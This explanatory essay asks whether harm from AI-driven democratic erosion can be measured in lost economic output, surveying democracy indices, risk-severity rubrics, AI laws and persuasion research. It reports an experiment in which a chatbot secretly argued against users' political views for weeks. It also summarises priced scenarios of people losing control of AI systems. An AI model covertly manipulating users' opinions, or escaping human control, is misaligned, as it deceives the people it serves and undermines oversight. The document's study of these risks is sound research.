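# Can the harm of AI-driven democratic erosion be measured in economic output?

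## What would have to be measured

Democratic erosion, also called democratic backsliding, is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other democratic institutions in a country that is still a democracy. Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed it up. For instance, fabricated video can mislead voters, and automated surveillance can help a government track its critics. People who assess the risks of AI have to compare this harm with very different ones, such as cyberattacks and industrial accidents. One way would be to express it as lost gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year.

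Four links connect AI to the harm:

1. AI changes institutions.
2. Institutions change output.
3. Output changes welfare, meaning how well people's lives go.
4. Some harm reaches welfare without passing through output. A journalist in prison for an article has lost something whether or not GDP moves.

An assessor can estimate the harm caused by lower output by multiplying three quantities: how much AI weakens institutions, how much weaker institutions lower output, and how much people lose when output falls. The errors multiply too, so if each quantity could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of eight. The assessor then adds the harm that doesn't come from lower output as a separate term.

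Assessors want a single scale because they have to rank risks and divide a budget among them. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 million dollars and cuts the chance of a 2-billion-dollar power failure by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of 20 million dollars, so it is worth buying. If the same 10 million dollars could instead protect an election from fabricated recordings, assessors could not make the same calculation without a dollar figure for the harm of a damaged election. Many AI risk assessments avoid this calculation by using severity rubrics, tables that sort different kinds of harm into common levels of seriousness, but a level such as "severe" cannot be compared with the price of a safeguard.

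### Lower income and slower growth

Studies of democracy and prosperity usually measure the outcome as real GDP per capita, which is GDP divided by population and adjusted for inflation so that years can be compared. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025), for example, uses the World Bank's series in 2015 US dollars and converts it to logarithms, so that the results can be read roughly as percentages of income.

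A change in institutions could affect this number in two ways, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which one occurs. A level effect moves a country onto a lower path, after which it grows as fast as before. A growth effect slows the country's growth for as long as the effect lasts. For example, a hypothetical country produces 40,000 dollars a head and would have grown by 2 percent a year. Under a level effect, its income drops 5 percent below that path and stays 5 percent below it. Under a permanent growth effect, its growth falls to 1.5 percent a year.

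| Years later | No change | Level 5 percent lower | Growth 1.5 percent, not 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48,760 | 46,322 | 46,422 |
| 25 | 65,624 | 62,343 | 58,038 |
| 50 | 107,664 | 102,280 | 84,210 |

After ten years the two cases are 100 dollars apart, far too little to notice in real data. After fifty years the level effect still reduces income by 5 percent, while the growth effect reduces it by 22 percent. So ten years of data can fit both, and anyone who projects the loss forward has to assume one of them, knowingly or not.

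In practice, a level effect usually takes years to appear in full. While income is moving towards the lower path, growth is below normal, and a researcher who looked only at those years could mistake this for a permanent slowdown. Economists therefore speak of the long-run effect, which is the total change in the level of income once it has fully adjusted to a lasting change in institutions. The best-known estimate in this field, that becoming a democracy raises GDP per capita by about 20 percent in the long run, is a level effect.

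### Backsliding, breakdown and hybrid regimes

Breakdown is the point at which a country no longer meets the minimum conditions for democracy. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt treat breakdown as an event and backsliding as a process, which may last many years and need not end in breakdown. Autocratization is a wider term that also covers dictatorships becoming harsher.

The main source of data on democratic erosion is the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), run from the University of Gothenburg. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of them. The project counts a decline only when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 add up to more than 0.1, so the damage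 in these 28 countries was already substantial. A smaller weakening of a democracy doesn't necessarily have the same roughly even chance of ending in autocracy.

Hybrid regimes fall between clear democracy and clear dictatorship, mixing elections with authoritarian practice. *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, in the Journal of Democracy, recounts how the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way identified an important type, competitive authoritarianism, in 2002. In these regimes, elections are still the main way to gain power and the opposition can sometimes win, but incumbents break the rules so often that the country falls short of the minimum standard for democracy. V-Dem has no "hybrid" category. Its nearest equivalent is the electoral autocracy, which holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to be meaningful.

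### From expert ratings to a score

V-Dem asks several thousand scholars and other country experts to rate features of countries' politics, such as government censorship or the independence of the election authority. A statistical model then combines their ratings and adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate. Research on democracy and income often uses two of the resulting indices, each running from 0 to 1.

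The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) defines the index as the average of two numbers. The first is a weighted mean of the components, in which elected officials and suffrage each have a weight of one eighth and the other three a weight of one quarter. The second is the product of all five. Both methods have respectable defenders. The mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, while a low score on any component pulls the product down, so universal suffrage adds little to it if officials invent the results.

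A country that scores 1 on elected officials and suffrage and 0.8 on the other components has a weighted mean of 0.85, a product of 0.512 and an index of 0.681. If its score for clean elections then halves to 0.4, the mean falls only to 0.75, but the product falls to 0.256 and the index to 0.503.

The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the government: courts and a legislature that can restrain it, the rule of law, and civil liberties. If P is the electoral index and L the score for these liberal features, the formula is

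0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score would receive 0.5 overall. Consider again the country that had an electoral score of 0.681 before its elections deteriorated. If its government had taken control of the courts at that point, lowering its liberal score from 0.9 to 0.5, the liberal index would have dropped from 0.61 to 0.40, while the electoral index would not have changed. A researcher's choice of index therefore determines which kinds of damage can appear in the results.

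Expert ratings of democracy may be biased. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic and marked countries down, but also that leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that these indicators miss. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the pessimism explanation on 334 V-Dem experts by asking a random half of them about world democracy first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), that half rated the trend in their own country at 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a gap that chance could easily produce, though the question order did make them more pessimistic about local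 restaurants. The result is somewhat reassuring, but changing the order of two questions is a mild nudge, so the experiment is weak evidence about pessimism that experts have held for years. But the experts' actual ratings also followed their views of the particular country more closely than their views of the world, as one would hope.

### From a score to yes or no

Many economists prefer to study what happens when a country stops being a democracy, which requires a variable with two values. The most common rule for V-Dem data comes from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg 2018). It classifies a country as a democracy if its electoral index is above 0.5 and it scores above 2, on scales from 0 to 4, for both multiparty elections and free and fair elections. By this rule, the invented country above, at 0.503, could still be a democracy. If its score for clean elections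 slipped from 0.40 to 0.39, its index would fall to 0.499 and it would be an autocracy.

Lührmann and colleagues concede that any such line is arbitrary. They cite a review that found at least 14 ways of using the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation, to divide democracies from autocracies, and at least 18 ways of using another dataset, Polity. Even with a fixed rule, the count is uncertain. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 74 to 95 once they allow for measurement error.

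One response is to try several lines, as Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt do. They place the line at an index's average over 1961–2023, then an eighth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above and below it. For the liberal index, the number of countries that lost democracy stays between 33 and 37. The comparison group, countries that stayed democratic throughout, shrinks from 73 with the most lenient line to 52 with the strictest.

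Reducing the scale to a yes-or-no variable also discards information. According to Nord and colleagues, the United States has lost 0.218 on the liberal index since 2023, and Mexico has lost 0.207 since 2019. Yet at the end of 2025 the United States still counted as an electoral democracy, while Mexico counted as a borderline electoral autocracy. A variable based on that threshold would show a breakdown in Mexico and no change in the United States. It could therefore miss harm from AI, which might well weaken a democracy for years without pushing it below the threshold.

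### What would have happened otherwise

Rich countries are more likely than poor ones to be democracies. Democracy may have made them rich, people may demand a say in government once they are better off, or something older, such as widespread schooling, may have led to both. The income gap between democracies and autocracies would be the same in each case, so the gap alone cannot establish the cause.

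A researcher needs to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same country without the change. Nobody can observe it, so the estimate usually comes from other countries. Suppose democracy breaks down in a country with an income of 10,000 dollars a head, and ten years later its income is 11,000. Similar countries that stayed democratic went from 10,000 to 12,000 over the same decade. The country grew, but the breakdown appears to have cost it 1,000 dollars a head.

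That conclusion assumes that the country would otherwise have grown like the others. If a banking crisis had both slowed its economy and brought a strongman to power, the crisis would account for some of the missing 1,000 dollars. Identification refers to the assumptions that allow a statistical association to be read as cause and effect, and much of the dispute over democracy and growth is about whether they hold. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt give an extreme case in which only very poor countries lose democracy and only rich ones keep it. A researcher could then learn little from the rich countries about how the poor ones would have fared if they had kept democracy.

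Measuring AI's effect on institutions requires a separate estimate of how elections, courts and the press would have developed without AI. Democracies were backsliding well before fabricated video became cheap to produce, so a decline that coincides with the spread of AI does not by itself show that AI caused it.

### An estimate or a stand-in

If an assessor does arrive at a believable figure for lost GDP, they could treat it as an estimate of one part of the harm and add whatever else people lose, or they could treat it as a proxy for the whole harm. The proxy is a fair guide only if the losses that don't show up in output are small or rise and fall roughly in step with lost GDP, and a study of GDP cannot establish either condition.

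Whether the figure is read as an estimate of economic loss or as a stand-in for all the harm matters most if the economic effect is zero or positive. That is plausible. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt mention a theory that autocrats, who don't have to please voters who want to consume more, may favour investors and so raise growth in some conditions. If democratic breakdown left output unchanged, the figure would be a good estimate of the economic loss, but using it as a stand-in for all the harm would imply that losing free elections does no harm.

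An assessor who treats the figure as an estimate then has to value the remaining harm without counting anything twice. This is difficult because people who say what they would give up to live in a democracy may already be including the prosperity they expect from it.

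## How AI risk assessments rate harm to democracy

Most people who assess AI risks today do not estimate how much economic output would be lost if AI damaged democracy. Some assign that damage a severity level on the same scale as deaths and financial losses. Others set thresholds only in deaths and dollars, and a few convert whole scenarios into money. Each method implies a judgment about how much democracy is worth relative to lives and money, but assessors rarely state it.

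### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

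Experts rated each risk within their expertise by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely the risk was to cause each level by 2030. A rubric described every level in ten columns, one for each kind of harm. Three of the columns are paraphrased below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minor violations, such as slight irregularities |
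| 2 Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" |

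Lock-in here means authoritarian rule that nobody can later undo. The breakdown of a single democracy, large or small, belongs one level lower.

On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18.0 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and false information a 12.8 percent chance (8.9 to 18.1). When they assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimates fell to 11 percent for power centralization and below 10 percent for false information. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest mean severity at 3.49 out of 5, while power centralization scored 3.47 and false information 3.44.

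Neither percentage is the chance that democracy collapses. Saeri and colleagues define power centralization as a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. Their category of false information covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate propaganda and surveillance count as a separate risk. Experts also had to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several kinds of harm, according to the dashboard published with the results by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. An expert who expected power centralization to cost 100 billion dollars without ending any democracy would therefore have put it in the top level, as would one who expected worldwide dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues accept that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, for instance because financial losses are easier to picture.

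There are also reasons to discount the percentages. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, and in earlier research domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry about AI more than their colleagues. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent for all 24 risks, a surprisingly high minimum for a list that includes exposure to toxic content. They disagreed most about how much probability to place on the top level, and they had no historical frequencies for power centralization.

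### Where the levels came from

The rubric's categories go back to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase wanted people to record AI incidents consistently. They separated tangible harm, which outsiders can observe and often express in money, from intangible harm, which they usually cannot observe directly. They included violations of democratic norms among their categories, but left severity to a future version of the framework.

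*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. The tool also rates the severity of each incident on a scale built from the CSET categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* displays the results on a scale from negligible to catastrophic, which MIT describes as adding "quantifiable criteria" to the CSET taxonomy. Saeri and colleagues adapted their rubric from the CSET framework and from severity scales that Mylius published in 2024.

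Saeri and colleagues then tested the rubric on six experts, who explained their reasoning as they filled in the survey. The experts thought 10 billion dollars was too low a threshold for a financial catastrophe, since estimates of some current damage already exceed that every year. The researchers raised it to 100 billion, which left a loss of 50 billion dollars too big for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". As this change shows, a few people matched the different types of harm at each level by adjusting them until they seemed right. That is a reasonable way to write a questionnaire but a weak basis for converting harm to elections into dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms listed at each level might not be equivalent, and that a better scale would need a dedicated study. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong beside more than 100 million deaths, whereas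 their rubric puts it beside more than 1 million.

### A million deaths and 100 billion dollars

The physical and financial columns can be compared directly if deaths are given a dollar value. US regulators do this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to avoid one death on average. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that US agencies routinely use values of 10 million dollars or more.

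At $10 million per death, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial loss in the same row. That $100 billion loss equals 10,000 deaths, which the physical column places one level down. The two columns agree quite well lower in the table, where one to ten deaths are worth $10 million to $100 million, which fits inside the third level. They diverge towards the top, where the rubric places the worst political outcomes.

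One objection is that the 10 million dollar value of a statistical life is an American figure, and people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the World Bank's 2025 figure for world GDP, about 111.3 trillion dollars. That is roughly 14,000 dollars a person, compared with about 86,000 in the United States. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, the worldwide average is about 1.6 million dollars. The *Playbook* uses a much lower value of 50,000 dollars, from the legal scholar Richard Posner.

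| Value of one life | One million deaths | Compared with the $100 billion anchor |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (US agencies) | $10 trillion | 100 times as much |
| $1.6 million (scaled to world income) | $1.6 trillion | 16 times as much |
| $50,000 (Stix and colleagues, after Posner) | $50 billion | Half as much |

The two columns would match exactly if a life were valued at $100,000. Few people would defend that value for a rich country, and it is low even as a world average.

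The financial anchor is also small relative to the economy. A loss of 100 billion dollars is 0.09 percent of annual world GDP, or just under eight hours of world output. An ordinary slowdown in growth costs many times more, and people don't generally treat it as a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths.

The rubric is awkward to apply to democracy because its financial column, unlike its democratic column, depends on the size of the country. Suppose, for illustration, that the breakdown of a democracy costs the country 1 percent of its output for one year. In a country with a GDP of 20 billion dollars, the loss is 200 million dollars, which counts as "severe", the same level as an authoritarian takeover in the democratic column. In the United States, the loss is about 310 billion dollars, which is "catastrophic" in the financial column, although the takeover is still "severe" in the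 democratic column.

The caveat about lock-in has larger consequences. If lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, and each death counts as a loss of 10 million dollars, the harm of lock-in comes to 1,000 trillion dollars, about nine years of world output. Someone who treated the harms in the top row as equivalent could therefore value lock-in at 100 billion dollars or at ten thousand times as much.

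### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Lawmakers have mostly avoided this difficulty by counting only deaths, injuries and property damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers later agreed to bring it closer to the Californian law. The death and dollar thresholds in these laws are far more consistent with each other than those in the top row of the Delphi rubric. At 10 million dollars per death, New York's 100 deaths equal 1 billion dollars.

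OpenAI uses a similar threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the change, a threshold based on deaths and economic damage is hard to apply to persuasion, because someone can swing an election without killing anyone or destroying property.

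European AI rules cover some political harms. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include deaths, serious harm to health, and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It also classes AI systems meant to influence election outcomes as high-risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the Act, singles out four risks, including large-scale manipulation, which it links to damage to democratic processes. Neither document assigns a number to these harms.

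| Instrument | People | Money | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top level in Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global collapse or lock-in |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion in damage | None |
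| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions in damage | None |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | Serious harm to property, no figure | Through fundamental rights, no figure |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Through large-scale manipulation, no figure |

Leaving out the number makes the fundamental-rights clause harder to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that, before acting on it, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how the infringement would show up in its own data. A threshold of 50 casualties is crude, but a company can tell when it has been crossed.

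Gomez and colleagues also tested an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention, using ten incidents and structured variations on them. The procedure worked well for sudden events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that accumulates. In one case, an AI system produced about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while millions together might reach 4 or 5. Even after the researchers grouped the images, the incident scored 3 in several categories of harm and no higher in any, and the scale had no way to combine categories.

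Democratic erosion tends to build up across many events rather than in one. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", and MIT says its incident scale cannot capture diffuse harms. A government that uses AI to watch one journalist, then ten, then a whole opposition party may never cause an incident large enough to report. Gomez and colleagues call such harms standing conditions and propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. In an election, a regulator using this method would act when fabricated recordings became unusually common, without having to put a price on each one, but someone would still have to decide how much fabrication is tolerable.

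### What Jones would spend to prevent extinction

The thresholds define when somebody must act, but they don't measure how much the action is worth. Jones estimates that value for one risk, human extinction caused by AI. He begins with the value of a statistical life. If people value their lives at 10 million dollars each, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each of them, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending worked.

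To allow for spending that works only partly, he models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety. Extinction may happen once, at the end of the period, and spending lowers its probability. The best share of income to spend, *s*, then satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States is about 56,000 dollars a year, so a life worth 10 million dollars equals about 180 years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η* and 1 percent for *δ*, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

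In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if a life is worth 5 million dollars. Since nobody knows the true values, he also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he put the appropriate amount at no less than 1 percent of US GDP, which is more than 310 billion dollars a year.

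The result depends heavily on assumptions about how much the spending reduces risk, for which there is hardly any evidence. What matters for democracy is that Jones uses GDP as the budget from which people pay for safety, and measures the harm itself as lives lost, valued at what people would pay to keep them. Measuring the harm as lost output would give a much smaller number. A person with 40 years left to live, in a country that produces 85,000 dollars per person a year, accounts for at most 3.4 million dollars of future output, about a third of the 10 million.

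Jones's model has no term for institutions. In it, people either die or go on living and consuming. If AI left everyone alive and just as rich, but under a dictatorship that nobody could remove, the model would show no loss. An economist could add that outcome, but would need to know how much less a life under such a regime is worth to the person living it. If it were worth 10 percent less, a 1 percent chance of permanent dictatorship would cost each American 10,000 dollars, even if GDP never fell. Jones's method can include this harm as a separate term that doesn't depend on output, but it doesn't supply the 10 percent.

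### Turning scenarios into dollars

Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, priced a wider range of outcomes. They studied scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, and wanted to sort them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, reasoning that disasters usually cost more when they hurt more people and last longer. They found 40 such scenarios in 130 publications, and 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough to price.

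One AI risk assessment put the harm of human extinction at 543.5 trillion dollars, the average of Posner's estimate of 600 trillion, which rests on 50,000 dollars a life, and the world's total wealth of 487 trillion. It put the harm of a pandemic that kills between a quarter and a third of humanity at 120 trillion dollars, also using 50,000 dollars a life. With the value that US agencies use, that figure would have been two hundred times as large. For a conflict between the United States and China, the assessment used the GDP that the world would lose, 5.5 trillion dollars. Because the figures mix the value of lives, a stock of wealth and a year's lost output, differences between scenarios may partly reflect the choice of method.

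In the scenario closest to political harm, an AI email assistant slowly makes people anxious and distrustful of one another. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would give an anxiety disorder to an extra 1 percent of American adults, or 2.74 million people, and multiplied that by $2,305 in yearly medical costs per person to get $6.32 billion a year. They call the estimate conservative, and it may be fair for medical costs, but it omits much of what a society loses when its members no longer trust each other, perhaps including the ability to run an election whose result the losers accept.

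Pricing also affected which scenarios appeared on their chart, because the researchers dropped those without a usable estimate. They set aside human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their say over the future, because it was too uncertain, and they list how to quantify it as an open question. Readers who see only the chart could conclude that political outcomes matter less, when they were left out because they were harder to price.

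Some assessments rate harm without units. In an early example, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, drew up a table of AI hazards with a typical case, a rough probability and a severity score for each. Multiplying the probability by the severity gives an expected severity. In a later extension of the table, "weakening democracy" scores 10, the same as mass unemployment, while concentration of power scores 13, autonomous weapons 16 and loss of control 30. "Mute news", the habit of feeding people only stories that match their views, scores 22.5, more than twice as much as weakening democracy, even though the danger to democracy is the main reason for worrying about it. These scores can rank hazards but, like the levels of a rubric, they cannot be compared with the price of a safeguard.

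### Why assessors still want one scale

Saeri and colleagues start from the need to divide a limited budget, and cite standard risk management advice to put most effort where likelihood multiplied by impact is greatest. They admit that comparing kinds of harm involves hard judgments, such as how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression, but they thought it worse to leave out rights and democracy. They consider some imprecision unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 risks. Their argument has considerable merit, because a risk manager who refuses to compare harms must still divide the budget, and so ends up making the comparison without examining it.

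Stix and colleagues chose money as their measure of harm because economic estimates are standardized and readily available. They concede that money may be an imperfect proxy, and mention measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives that would need more research.

Hoffmann and Frase argue for a common structure for recording AI incidents. If everyone used the same categories, researchers could combine their records and see which harms were becoming more frequent. People would have to agree on what counts as a violation of democratic norms, which is difficult, but they wouldn't have to put a dollar value on each violation.

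## Evidence that AI erodes democracy

Severity levels and thresholds describe how bad it would be if AI damaged democracy, but they don't measure how much damage AI actually does. Researchers have studied some of the ways AI could erode democracy much better than others. They can test persuasion by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot, but the evidence on elections comes from individual cases because such experiments aren't possible there. Evidence on repression comes from records of what police forces bought and where people protested. Work on the concentration of wealth and power is mostly theoretical.

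### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade them of it. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

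AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. It beat the debaters even though they chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
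| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters wrote replies of 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which claims were false.

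The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

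In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation and measured its effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

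The researchers then counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were on a ballot. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, and about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

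The covert arguments persuaded people less than an open conversation did, partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make them. The researchers chose basic income as the topic because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and partway through they added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot still mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Even among people who did receive the covert arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

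Politics may come up even less in ordinary use. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, although the midterm elections were weeks away. About 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation. Covert persuasion also hurt the chatbot commercially, since users in that group rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

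A determined company could sway opinions more than this experiment did. The chatbot raised basic income at most once in a conversation, and the researchers changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be persuasive. But opinions about basic income are easier to move than opinions about abortion or a well-known candidate.

The two results are easier to compare after accounting for how many voters are reached. Suppose a fifth of voters use a chatbot that secretly favours one candidate, and it moves its users by 1 point. The candidate's share of the vote would rise by 0.2 points. If 2 percent of voters instead had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, the share would rise by about 0.4 points. Either shift could decide a very close race, but few races are that close.

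### From opinions to institutions

Persuasion usually erodes democratic institutions only if it changes who wins an election and the winner then weakens them. Even a large shift in opinion doesn't damage democracy by itself. Campaigns are supposed to persuade people, and a voter who changes their mind about basic income doesn't affect the courts or the electoral commission.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a covert campaign raises an aspiring autocrat's chance of victory from 45 to 47 percent, and that in office the autocrat would lower the country's score on V-Dem's liberal index by 0.2. The expected fall in the score due to the campaign is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. V-Dem records a decline only when the score falls by more than 0.1, which is 25 times as much. An assessor who took the 21-point shift as a measure of harm would greatly overstate the harm. The calculation also assumes that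 the other side does not use the same technology, which would cancel some of the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not entirely remove the danger. If every campaign depended on the same few models, the companies that control them could give some campaigns an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for. This influence would not be visible in vote totals, and it concerns who holds power more than what voters believe.

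In countries that are becoming less democratic, governments already in office do most of the recorded damage. Nord and colleagues find media censorship in 32 of these 44 countries and repression of civil society in 30. In the United States, the score for the legislature's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections stayed stable. Better chatbots might help such governments win or keep office, but the governments would not need chatbots for most of what they then do.

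### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024 and named AI among its reasons. Călin Georgescu, an independent who had polled below 1 percent four weeks earlier, won the first round on 24 November with almost 23 percent. He had campaigned mostly on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The court confirmed the result on 2 December, but two days later the authorities released intelligence notes on the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarizes the ruling, which refers to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, unlabelled advertising and undeclared funding. The summary gives no example of a fabricated recording or an AI-written post.

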